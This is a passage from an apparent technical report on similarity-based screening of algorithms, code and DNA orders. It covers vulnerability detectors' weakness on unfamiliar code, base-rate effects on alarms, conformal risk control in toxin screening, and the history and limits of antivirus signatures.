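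The small fall also doesn't show that language models can handle a truly new algorithm. A task counted as "unseen" if it was missing from the examples in the prompt, but the models had probably been trained on many programs for the same task. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on another collection, which contains solutions to 104 programming problems. Kitsios and colleagues think these scores were high because the collection defines clones more strictly, though they accept that the models may have memorised some of the solutions.

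Better training helps the specialised models too. When Kitsios and colleagues retrained them with a contrastive loss like the one described earlier, F1 on unfamiliar tasks rose by 9 percentage points on average. The largest gain in accuracy was CodeBERT's on the Stack Overflow answers, from 50% to 85%. The best model also varied by task, so a screener might gain from using several representations. For example, only CodeGrid did well on code for secure hashing, with 94% accuracy.

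These results concern missed matches, because the software always received both pieces of code. This is like screening a new program when the library already contains the right entry. A matcher with a perfect score would identify every rewritten MD5. It would also correctly find no match for a cipher unlike any in the library, but the screener would still not know whether that cipher was safe.

### Detectors trained on safe and unsafe code

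A model can also learn to predict safety directly. Vulnerability detectors train on functions people labelled vulnerable or safe, and they need no library of known examples when they run. They still classify new code by features it shares with old code, so their results on unfamiliar code help test the argument that screening by similarity misses new designs.

Several studies found that detectors score much lower on code from outside the collection they were trained on. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, trained detectors on existing collections and tested them on BenchVul, a separate set of functions they had checked by hand. A detector trained on the BigVul collection scored 0.776 on other code from BigVul but only 0.519 on BenchVul, which is close to guessing because half the functions in BenchVul are vulnerable. The score of a detector trained on another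 collection, CVEfixes, fell from 0.713 to 0.607.

Detectors also did poorly on newer vulnerabilities. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports F1 scores of just 3.5 to 8.7 out of 100 in tests on flaws from a later period than the training data. Two detectors found nearly every vulnerable function, but only about 2% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable. The scores are this low partly because vulnerable functions were rare in the test, so even a small false alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct ones.

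*VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on three projects that were not in its training data, and the share of vulnerable functions it found fell from 44% to 28%. The detector did no better on the original source code than on code that another model had reconstructed from compiled programs, so the reconstruction does not seem to explain the fall. However, the test contained only about thirty vulnerable functions among just over a thousand, so some of the difference could be chance.

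Detectors do not always score much lower on unfamiliar code. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports a loss of only 4–6% for its own models and attributes the small loss to cleaner, more varied training data and to models that read longer stretches of code. Li and colleagues also built a cleaner training collection, TitanVul. A detector trained on it scored 0.584 on other code from TitanVul but 0.767 on BenchVul, and adding artificial examples to the training data raised its BenchVul score to 0.874. So at least part of the weakness on unfamiliar code comes from bad training data. But TitanVul and BenchVul draw on the same seven older collections, with duplicates removed, and the software that generated the artificial training examples also generated some of BenchVul. BenchVul may therefore be more familiar to these detectors than a new project would be.

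The most direct test of the argument is *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026), which measured how far each function was from the training examples. The functions came in pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two versions share most of their text, so a detector can tell them apart only by noticing the repair.

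One study turned each function into a vector, found its nearest neighbour among the training examples and sorted the test functions into ten equal groups by distance. A detector based on CodeBERT was right 83% of the time in the nearest group and 48% of the time in the farthest, which is about the same as guessing. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, fell from 68% to 54% across the same range. Its average confidence barely changed, from about 0.81 to 0.78, so a screener who relied on it would have had almost no warning that accuracy had dropped.

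However, code's distance from the training examples was a poor predictor of whether the CodeBERT detector would get it wrong. Ranking the detector's errors above its correct answers by distance gave an AUC of 0.59, not much better than guessing (0.5). The most distant code was also not the hardest. Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than those in the training data, were farthest from the training examples on average, but the detector was right on 57% of them, compared with 52% for code from unfamiliar projects.

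The pairs show that similarity is a poor guide to safety when the important difference is small. On unfamiliar projects, the detector labelled both versions correctly in only 19% of pairs. Combined with its 52% accuracy on single functions, this means it gave both versions the same label in about two-thirds of pairs. Ievtushenko and colleagues also ranked the repaired functions by their similarity to vulnerable training examples. The detector wrongly flagged 9% of the least similar tenth and 59% of the most similar tenth.

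These results support the second and third premises, with some limits. The detectors were small by current standards, and Ievtushenko and colleagues often gave them only the lines around a repair. The flaws were familiar kinds of memory and resource error in unfamiliar code. An algorithm with a new kind of weakness would presumably be even harder to detect, but these tests do not measure how much harder.

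### New designs made of known parts

Most new designs reuse old ideas. Many secret ciphers do, and so do many optimisation methods named after animals. A screener might therefore identify every part of a new design and call the whole design safe if every part is safe.

This fails because the security of a combination depends on how its parts fit together. ChaCha20 encrypts a message *M* by combining it with a stream of scrambled bits, *S*, which depends on the key and a starting number. Suppose a cautious programmer encrypts everything twice but uses the same key and starting number both times. The result is

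*M* ⊕ *S* ⊕ *S* = *M*

The second encryption cancels the first, so the program sends the original message. A screen would find two uses of ChaCha20 and no other cipher.

Other mistakes of this kind are harder to see. Suppose a payment service shares a secret key with each customer and wants to detect forged instructions. The customer puts the key in front of the message, hashes both with SHA-256 and sends the hash along with the message as a tag. The service repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tag is different. This looks sound, because nobody can find the key from the hash. Leaving out some details, SHA-256 works like this:

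```
state = starting value
for each block of (key + message):
    state = c(state, block)
tag = state
```

Here `c` is the function that mixes each block into the running state. The tag is the final state, so an attacker who intercepts it can continue the calculation. If the message is "pay 100 to Ben", the attacker starts from its tag, mixes in a block that contains "and 900 to Eve", and gets the correct tag for the longer message. The attacker needs only the length of the key, which is easy to guess. SHA-256 adds filler to the end of the original message, so the forged message has stray characters in the middle, but a carelessly written program may ignore them.

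SHA-256 itself is not at fault. Finding two messages with the same hash is still extremely difficult, which is the usual reason for calling it safe. HMAC, the standard solution, uses the same function but hashes the key and message first, then hashes the result again with the key. The attacker sees only the second hash and so cannot continue the first. A screen that lists hash functions by name would rate both designs the same, although HMAC is safe and the other design is open to forgery.

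A part known to be unsafe can also make an algorithm look weaker than it is, as when a screen finds DES inside Triple DES. In either case, the safety of one part doesn't determine the safety of the whole algorithm.

A library can include known bad combinations, just as it can include AES in ECB mode. An entry for "secret key followed by message, hashed with SHA-256" would catch a common mistake, and the data-flow graph would show the order of the two inputs. But someone has to discover each bad combination before it can be added, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Fifty parts can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, not counting the different ways to connect them.

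## Turning a similarity score into a decision

Comparing a new algorithm with the library produces a score, but the screener still has to decide whether to let the algorithm through. The decision depends on how high the score must be to count as a match and on how the screener treats an algorithm that matches nothing.

### Moving the threshold

Take a screen that looks only for unsafe algorithms. A tester tries it on five unsafe and ten safe programs and notes how similar each one is to its closest unsafe entry:

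```
unsafe:  0.95  0.90  0.82  0.74  0.55
safe:    0.78  0.66  0.58  0.47  0.41  0.35  0.30  0.22  0.15  0.08
```

The number of errors of each kind depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Unsafe programs missed | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 10 |

No threshold classifies all 15 programs correctly, because one safe program scores 0.78 and two unsafe ones score lower. Lowering the threshold can reduce misses, but it can also add false alarms. Reducing both at once requires a comparison method that better separates the scores of safe and unsafe programs.

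Lowering the threshold for matches with "safe" entries has the opposite effect, because it admits more programs that only weakly resemble a safe one and so produces more false negatives. The simple rule given at the start used one threshold for both labels, but a cautious screener would use two, such as 0.6 for a match with an unsafe entry and 0.95 for a match with a safe one.

The right setting also depends on what each error costs. If an expert review costs £500 and a weak cipher that gets through costs £50,000 on average, a reliable review is worth paying for whenever the chance that the cipher is weak is above 500/50,000, or 1%. To estimate that chance from a similarity score, the screener also needs to know how common unsafe algorithms are among the submissions. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the algorithm is unsafe.

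### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 submissions are unsafe. The screen catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones:

```
correct alarms:   90% of 10     =    9
false alarms:      1% of 9,990  ≈  100
```

The screen raises about 109 alarms, and only 9 of them, or 8%, are right. Many people expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare unsafe items are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In general, if *p* is the share of submissions that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that the screen catches and *f* the share of safe ones that it flags, then

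chance that an alarm is right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, *f* matters much more than *d*. Catching all ten unsafe algorithms would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 8% to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this reasoning to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. In its example, the network produces a million log entries a day, and two intrusions affect ten entries each. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags no more than about one ordinary entry in 100,000.

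Axelsson also cites studies of people who run power stations, factories and ships, which suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Nobody had tested this in computer security when he wrote. If it also holds for screening, a reviewer who gets eleven false alarms for every correct one may start to dismiss them all. A higher threshold might then stop more unsafe algorithms in practice, even though the software would flag fewer of them.

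An algorithm that passes the screen is very probably safe, since only one of the roughly 9,900 that pass is unsafe. This is mostly because unsafe algorithms are rare. A screen that passed everything would also be right 99.9% of the time.

### What a test on known cases leaves out

The detection rate in such calculations usually comes from a test on algorithms that the tester already knows about. Novel designs tend to score low against every entry, so the test can give far too high a figure. Here are the same ten unsafe submissions, with four novel designs among them:

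| Kind of unsafe algorithm | Number | Chance of detection | Expected detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the library, perhaps rewritten | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |
| Novel design | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| All | 10 | 61% | 6.1 |

A test on known cases would show a detection rate of 95%, although the screen catches only 61% of all the unsafe algorithms it receives. Catching every known one would raise the overall rate only to 64%, while catching half of the novel ones would raise it to 77%.

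The screener rarely knows how many unsafe submissions are novel, because most of those that get through leave no record. A tester can get a rough idea of how the screen handles novel designs by removing a whole family of known unsafe items from the library and then screening them as if they were new.

### Why the nearest label is not enough

Without a threshold, a screen could simply return the label of the nearest entry. Suppose an uncatalogued cipher scores 0.12 against AES, 0.11 against DES and less against everything else in the toy library. The screen would return AES's label, "safe". The rule can only match a cipher to a library entry, so it is bound to misidentify this one, which is neither AES nor DES. The safety verdict could still be right, but only by luck, and a trivial edit might have reversed it.

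Computer vision has the same problem when an image shows something that was not in the training pictures. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined it. In closed-set recognition, every item belongs to a class that the system learned in training, while in open-set recognition some items belong to other classes. An open-set system must therefore be able to answer "unknown".

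Their example is a program that learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. A common type of classifier draws a boundary between the dogs and the other animals and labels everything on one side a dog, however little it resembles any dog in the training pictures. If a raccoon falls on that side, the program calls it a dog.

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all the training examples "open space". They measure the danger of labelling it as follows:

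open space risk = open space labelled "dog" / all space labelled "dog"

A good open-set system keeps a weighted sum of open space risk and errors on the training examples low. If only the training errors counted, the system could label huge regions without any evidence. The sum still has to include those errors, because the system could otherwise avoid all open space risk by hardly ever recognising a dog. The paper's method adds a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, so that only items between the two boundaries count as dogs.

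A similarity threshold has much the same purpose, since it stops a label from applying to anything too far from a library entry. Scheirer and other researchers later showed how a threshold on a suitable probability can control open space risk, in work summarised on the research group's page at UCCS, a university in Colorado. But a threshold cannot help with a new design that is close to a known one, such as the version of ChaCha20 with its additions replaced by XOR.

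Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × classes in training / (classes in testing + classes to recognise))

If the toy library's six algorithms were the only ones ever submitted, openness would be 1 − √(12/12) = 0. If 24 different algorithms were submitted, it would be 1 − √(12/30), or about 37%. A screener cannot calculate openness in advance without knowing how many kinds of algorithm will be submitted. A larger library does not solve this problem, because nobody can collect examples of everything that might be submitted.

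*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) treats "unknown" as a temporary label. In a screen, an unmatched algorithm would get its own library entry once somebody had studied it. Until then, the screener needs a rule for dealing with it.

### Admit, refuse or refer

A screener can admit an algorithm that matches nothing, refuse it or refer it to a person. If 300 of the 10,000 submissions match nothing and 4 of those are unsafe, the results are:

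| Rule | Unsafe algorithms admitted | Safe algorithms refused | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 296 | 0 |
| Refer | depends on the reviewers | depends on the reviewers | 300 |

A denylist blocks only what matches something known to be bad and admits everything else, which is how antivirus products have traditionally worked. It suits cases where nearly all new items are harmless and mistakes are easy to correct. For example, if an unfamiliar sorting method turns out to be slow, a programmer can replace it. However, a denylist also admits every unsafe design that has no match on the list.

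One option is to refuse any algorithm that isn't on an allowlist, a list of those known to be good. This works best when a few approved algorithms meet almost every need and a mistake would be serious. Cryptography fits well, because a programmer who cannot use a home-made cipher can nearly always use AES. However, an allowlist also keeps out improvements. One written before ML-KEM became a standard, for example, would have blocked it until somebody updated the list.

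Sending unmatched items to a person is best when there are few of them and an expert can judge them on their merits. At two hours each, 300 reviews would take one person 15 weeks. Two hours is also far too short to assess a new cipher. Experts studied SIKE for more than four years before anyone broke it.

Referring an algorithm for review postpones the choice between admitting and refusing it. The screener still has to decide whether to allow its use during the review, and what to do if the review ends without a clear answer, as some will. The default can depend on the algorithm's purpose. For example, a screener can refuse unknown ciphers until a review is complete but let programmers use unknown sorting methods in the meantime.

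Some intrusion detectors follow a similar policy and treat anything unusual as suspect. Axelsson notes that they can detect new attacks, which signature-based detectors tend to miss, but that an attacker may be able to train them to treat harmful activity as normal. A screen that adds each accepted algorithm to its library has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of AES losing one round at a time.

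### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face the same choices, and researchers have measured some of the results. A customer submits a sequence of letters that stand for the four building blocks of DNA, and the company makes the molecule. A few sequences belong to dangerous viruses or carry instructions for making toxins.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the procedure from inside the industry. A company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The work is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. In this report's terms, the companies run a denylist, referring matches to a person and admitting orders that match nothing.

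*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that automates the comparison. It splits an order into short, overlapping pieces, much as winnowing does with text, and looks for exact matches with pieces of known hazards or predicted variants of them. To reduce false alarms, its designers removed pieces that also occur in harmless sequences. The system returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". A company can overrule this answer, but the answer is final for benchtop machines, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

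Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 96% matched nothing, and the system would have denied about 0.4%. The researchers investigated the matches and found no random false alarms, since every denied sequence was closely related to the hazard it matched. Some came from relatives of a listed virus, so whether denying them was a mistake depends on how broadly each entry on the hazard list should apply.

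These results explain why companies accept unmatched orders. Refusing them would have stopped 96% of this work, unless the companies also kept a very large library of harmless sequences. However, the test used ordinary commercial orders, so it measured false alarms but could not measure how many dangerous sequences the system would let through.

### Setting a limit on misses

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a stated limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it for machine learning in general in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). To use it, the screener needs a calibration set, a collection of known hazards not used to build the screen.

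The obvious approach is to choose the highest threshold that misses no more than, say, 5% of the calibration set. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this does not guarantee a 5% limit on new items, because the calibration set may happen to contain hazards that are easier to detect than usual. Conformal risk control allows for this by adding one imaginary hazard and counting it as a miss. If the threshold misses *m* of the *n* calibration hazards, the rule is:

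(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 hazards and a limit of 5%, *m* can be at most 4, so the screener picks the highest threshold that misses four or fewer.

Adding the next dangerous order to the 99 calibration hazards makes a hundred, and the threshold misses at most five of them, even if the new order is one of the misses. If the new order comes from the same source as the calibration hazards, it is equally likely to be any one of the hundred (statisticians call this exchangeability), so the chance that the threshold misses it is at most 5%. This guarantee is an average over many calibration sets and new orders, so a particular threshold can do worse.

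Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that marks polyps in medical images. They set a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp that the program could miss, and it missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

A small calibration set cannot support a strict limit. Even with no misses, the left side of the rule is 1/(*n* + 1), so the lowest limit that 55 hazards can support is 1.8%, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 hazards.

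The method also assumes that lowering the threshold never increases the error. This holds for misses, but the share of alarms that are wrong can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail badly for such errors. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to them, provided the calibration set is large enough for the number of thresholds considered.

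In a screen for hazards, a limit on misses places no limit on false alarms. A screen can always meet it by flagging everything.

### CRC-Screen and unfamiliar families

Hasan (2026) found this in *CRC-Screen* when he applied conformal risk control to toxins from unfamiliar families. He took 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public database. He removed one family of venomous animals at a time, such as cone snails or wolf spiders, and tested the screen on the toxins from that family. The limit on misses was 5%.

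The first version scored each protein by its highest Jaccard similarity to a known toxin, based on short runs of amino acids. With whole families held out, it met the limit only by flagging every harmless protein in all ten tests. Some calibration toxins scored so low that the threshold had to fall below every harmless test protein's score.

Hasan's result shows that a strict limit on misses cannot make a score useful if the score barely separates harmful items from harmless ones. DNA companies' screens might not flag everything, though. Hasan deliberately used a simple measure of similarity, and he could not compare it with commercial systems because the companies do not publish their procedures.

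Hasan's remedy was to add two scores based on a written description of the protein, which gives its name, source organism, keywords and function:

- **Ratings by language models.** Five models from different companies each estimate how hazardous the protein is. The system drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the other three.
- **Similarity of meaning.** Another model turns the description into a vector, and the system measures how close it is to the descriptions of known toxins.

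The system combines the scores so that raising any one of them never makes a protein look safer. The table shows results averaged across the ten families.

| Scores used | Toxins missed | Harmless proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity | 0% | 100% |
| Language models | 0% | 1.75% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Both scores based on the description | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

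Adding sequence similarity to the other two scores made the results slightly worse, since for an unfamiliar family it was little more than noise.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Toxins from a missing family do not come from the same source as the calibration toxins, so exchangeability fails. To allow for this, Hasan added a term for the difference between calibration and test scores, which raised the limit from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. Even these limits are not strict, because he estimated the difference only roughly.

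The tests were also small, with between 5 and 29 toxins in each family. A screen that misses 45% of toxins on average would still catch all five in the smallest family about one time in twenty. With all three scores, the system wrongly flagged one harmless protein in 276 tests. At that rate, if one order in 10,000 were dangerous, the system would produce about 36 false alarms for every correct one.

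The largest doubt is about the descriptions, which Hasan treats as part of the order but took from a database where experts had already recorded what each protein does. He chose the toxins by their "toxin" keyword, and keywords are part of the description, so unless he removed that keyword, the descriptions identified the toxins as toxins. The language models' training data probably also included information about many of these toxins, and their instructions listed a few of them as examples. A newly designed protein would have no expert record, and a customer could describe it wrongly or dishonestly. Hasan did not test the system on deliberately misleading descriptions.

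So the study shows that information about function can succeed where resemblance fails, if someone has already established the function, which is the difficult part for a novel design.

### Redesigned proteins and new rules

AI tools that design proteins make this more pressing. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that such tools could design proteins that have a known harmful function but a sequence that existing screens do not recognise. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that some screening tools missed proteins redesigned with AI, and that updating the tools improved detection.

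The redesigned proteins were based on known hazards, so the screens had failed to match them to entries already in their databases. The improvement therefore gives little reason to expect a screen to recognise a hazard with an entirely new function.

US policy on DNA screening has been moving away from relying on resemblance alone. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that from 13 October 2026 companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, but that eleven days before that date the government had not issued the promised guidance. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House replaced its earlier framework on 5 November. The new policy applies to people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research and takes full effect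 in October 2027.

Under this policy, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. This prevents a laboratory from skipping the screen, but the screening system may still authorise sequences that match nothing, so the rule does not address hazards that the screen cannot recognise.

NIST will also test the screening systems, including by trying to defeat them, so companies' own assurances will no longer be the only evidence that the systems work. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, likewise recommends basing enforceable rules on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what a screening system can do. If NIST holds out whole families of hazards, as Hasan did, its tests will better estimate how many unfamiliar hazards get through than tests on sequences already in the library would.

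## Comparison with signature-based malware detection

Antivirus companies have screened programs by their similarity to known malware for over thirty years, on a far larger scale than anyone has screened algorithms. Their experience shows how well the method can work, but it applies to new algorithms only where screening them is like detecting malware.

### How analysts make a malware signature

A malware signature is usually a short sequence of bytes that appears in the malware and almost nowhere else. At first, experts chose these sequences by hand. They translated the machine code into readable instructions, set aside the parts that varied between copies, and looked for a passage that an ordinary program was unlikely to contain. This was slow, and Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1995) reported in *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses* that experts could barely keep up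 with the more than three new viruses being written each day.

Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold of IBM published a statistical method for choosing signatures in 1994. Kephart, in *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, an IBM patent, describes the steps:

1. An analyst runs an infected program on an isolated computer, next to decoy programs for the virus to infect. This produces several copies of the virus.
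2. The software compares the copies and discards the bytes that differ. It also discards stored data, such as text and numbers, because data is more likely to change than instructions are.
3. From what remains, the software lists every sequence of a chosen length, usually between 12 and 36 bytes.
4. It estimates how likely each sequence is to appear in ordinary programs, using a large collection of them.
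5. It keeps the sequences with the lowest estimates, provided that these are below a set limit.

Here is the second step with three made-up copies:

```
copy 1:   1F 8A 5C 07 E2 18 44 90
copy 2:   73 02 5C 07 E2 18 44 1B
copy 3:   C4 6D 5C 07 E2 18 44 F8
kept:           5C 07 E2 18 44
```

The fourth step is harder than it looks. Most 16-byte sequences never occur in the collection of ordinary programs, so simply counting them would give zero for nearly every candidate. Kephart's method therefore builds its estimates from shorter pieces, which are common enough to count. For three bytes A, B and C, the usual formula is:

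p(ABC) ≈ p(AB) × p(BC) / p(B)

Suppose AB makes up one in 1,000 byte pairs in ordinary programs, BC makes up one in 500, and B makes up one in 100 single bytes. The estimate for ABC is 0.001 × 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Repeating the calculation gives estimates for longer sequences. A candidate made entirely of common pieces gets a high estimate, even if the whole sequence never appears in the collection.

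The scanner can also flag sequences that differ from the signature by a few bytes. This catches slightly altered copies of the virus but raises the risk of a false alarm, so the software estimates that risk too.

The last step is to distribute the signature. In another IBM patent, Arnold, Chess and colleagues describe a system that does this automatically. When it detects an infection on one computer, it extracts a signature, adds it to a database and immediately starts scanning with it, which protects the rest of the network from the same virus or an altered form of it.

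This method doesn't depend on what the chosen bytes do. They might come from the part of the virus that deletes files, or from a harmless routine that the virus's author happened to write in an unusual way. Bytes from either part would identify that virus, but there is no reason to expect them to match an unrelated virus that also deletes files.

### The parts of a YARA rule

Analysts also write signatures by hand, often for YARA, a free tool that searches files for patterns. This rule looks for a harmless greeting:

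```
rule Greeting
{
    meta:
        description = "Harmless example: files with a greeting"
    strings:
        $text  = "good morning" nocase
        $bytes = { 67 6F 6F 64 ?? 64 61 79 }
    condition:
        $text or #bytes > 2
}
```

The "meta" part is for human readers, and YARA does not process it, as TechRepublic's *How to write YARA rules for improving your security and malware detection* explains. The "strings" part lists the patterns, and "nocase" makes YARA ignore capitalization. The numbers in curly brackets are bytes that spell "good" and "day", and the question marks between them stand for any single byte, so the pattern matches both "good day" and "good-day". The condition requires a file to contain "good morning" at least once or the byte pattern more than twice.

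A pattern can also skip a variable number of bytes. This one looks for the first two constants that MD5 adds to its data, up to 60 bytes apart:

```
{ 78 A4 6A D7 [0-60] 56 B7 C7 E8 }
```

A YARA rule can serve as an entry in a library of algorithms. The "strings" and "condition" parts hold the pattern, and the "meta" part has room for the verdict, the reason for it and the date of the last review.

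### Heuristics, behaviour monitoring and anomaly detection

Antivirus products do not rely on signatures alone. The other methods differ in what they look for, and each has a rough equivalent for algorithms:

| Method | What it looks for | Example in malware | Equivalent for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | a pattern from a known item | a byte sequence from one virus | the constants of MD5 |
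| Heuristic | features that are common in harmful items | a malformed program file | nested loops that suggest a slow method |
| Behaviour monitoring | forbidden actions while a program runs | an attempt to change other programs | a sort that exceeds its time limit |
| Anomaly detection | departures from what is normal | a program that suddenly opens thousands of files | a cipher that no other product uses |

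A heuristic can flag malware that nobody has seen before if it shares features with older malware. Programmers once wrote all such heuristics by hand, but a computer can also learn them from examples. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes each file with up to 2,568 numbers, which cover features including its size, how often each byte value occurs, whether its digital certificate is self-signed and what warnings appear when software tries to read it. A classifier then learns which combinations are typical of malware. This is still a comparison with known examples, although the classifier doesn't need to match a file to any particular one.

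Anomaly detection needs a record of normal activity but no examples of malware. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, suggested reporting events that were rare in normal use, once they passed a threshold. But unusual activity is often harmless, so someone who installs new software or reorganises an archive may trigger an alarm.

Behaviour monitoring depends instead on a list of forbidden actions. It can stop a completely unfamiliar program, but only if someone has described the harmful action in advance and the program attempts it while the monitor is running.

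### Cohen's proof

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He then proved that no detector can classify every program correctly. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that can examine any program and always answers correctly, either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Somebody could then write a program, C, that runs D on C's own code.
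3. If D answers "virus", C stops without infecting anything. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.
4. So if D answers "virus", C is harmless and D is wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", C is a virus and D is wrong again.
6. D was supposed to be right about every program, so no such detector can exist.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem but warns against reading too much into it. The proof shows only that any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program. A detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could also avoid missing any viruses by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none.

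Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. But every scheme can be defeated by some virus, and he expected viruses and defences to keep adapting to each other.

The proof also does not strictly apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. In principle, a tester could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. This is infeasible in practice because a computer with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with over 39,000 digits.

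Cohen argued that detecting viruses precisely by their behaviour is also impossible. A compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so a detector would have to check the input first, which brings back the original problem. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behaviour monitor could not be perfect. The two positions are compatible because Cohen was considering whether a detector can predict an infection, while a monitor only has to interrupt a forbidden action when a program attempts it. The remaining difficulty, Evans says, is to define the forbidden actions precisely enough to stop harmful ones without blocking useful programs.

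Rice's theorem sets the same limit for any non-trivial behaviour, so a perfect screen for unsafe algorithms is also impossible. The proof does not show how often an imperfect screen fails, so people have to measure the failure rate.

### How unknown attacks went unnoticed

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) was an early large study of zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before anyone has publicly disclosed them. It used records from Symantec, an antivirus company, of the programs that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008, including programs that nobody thought were malicious at the time.

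Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that were by then public, identified the malicious files that Symantec had linked to each one, and searched the old records for the earliest copy. If a computer had downloaded a copy before the flaw became public, somebody had carried out a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. Attackers had used them for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, or 312 days on average. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the records included at most 102 targeted computers, but the other three affected between 20,000 and 1.5 million.

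After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think other criminals were reusing methods that had already worked. But by then, antivirus companies could write signatures for them.

These figures describe how long attackers used undisclosed flaws, so they measure missed malware only indirectly. They are also incomplete, because some attacks may have begun before the records did, and the method missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported for the period. The data is about fifteen years old, and antivirus products have changed a great deal since.

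### Why the order of testing matters

By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting near-perfect F1 scores, some as high as 0.99, for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that flawed test design often inflated these scores. It examined three classifiers using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years and identified two common faults in test design.

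One mistake in evaluating malware classifiers is to ignore time. Suppose a malware family first appears in January and a new variant follows in June. If a researcher divides the apps at random, the June variant may go into the training set and the January original into the test set. Detecting the original then counts toward the classifier's measured accuracy, even though the classifier used information that nobody had in January. A fair test trains the classifier only on older apps and tests it on newer ones.

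The other fault was to test on an unrealistic share of malware. This can change the F1 score considerably, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose it detects 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps:

| Share of malware in the test | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.62 |

*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that classifiers may not perform consistently even when they are regularly retrained on new malware to counter the effects of time.

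Both faults could easily affect a test of algorithm screening. For example, a tester might list SIKE as unsafe in a library and find that the screen recognises variants of it. That would not show what the screen would have done in early July 2022, before the attack, when the library could not have listed SIKE as unsafe.

### Malware that every scanner first missed

More recent evidence comes from EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues' collection of over 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days for the products to update their detections, then checked the results again. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the uncertain cases.

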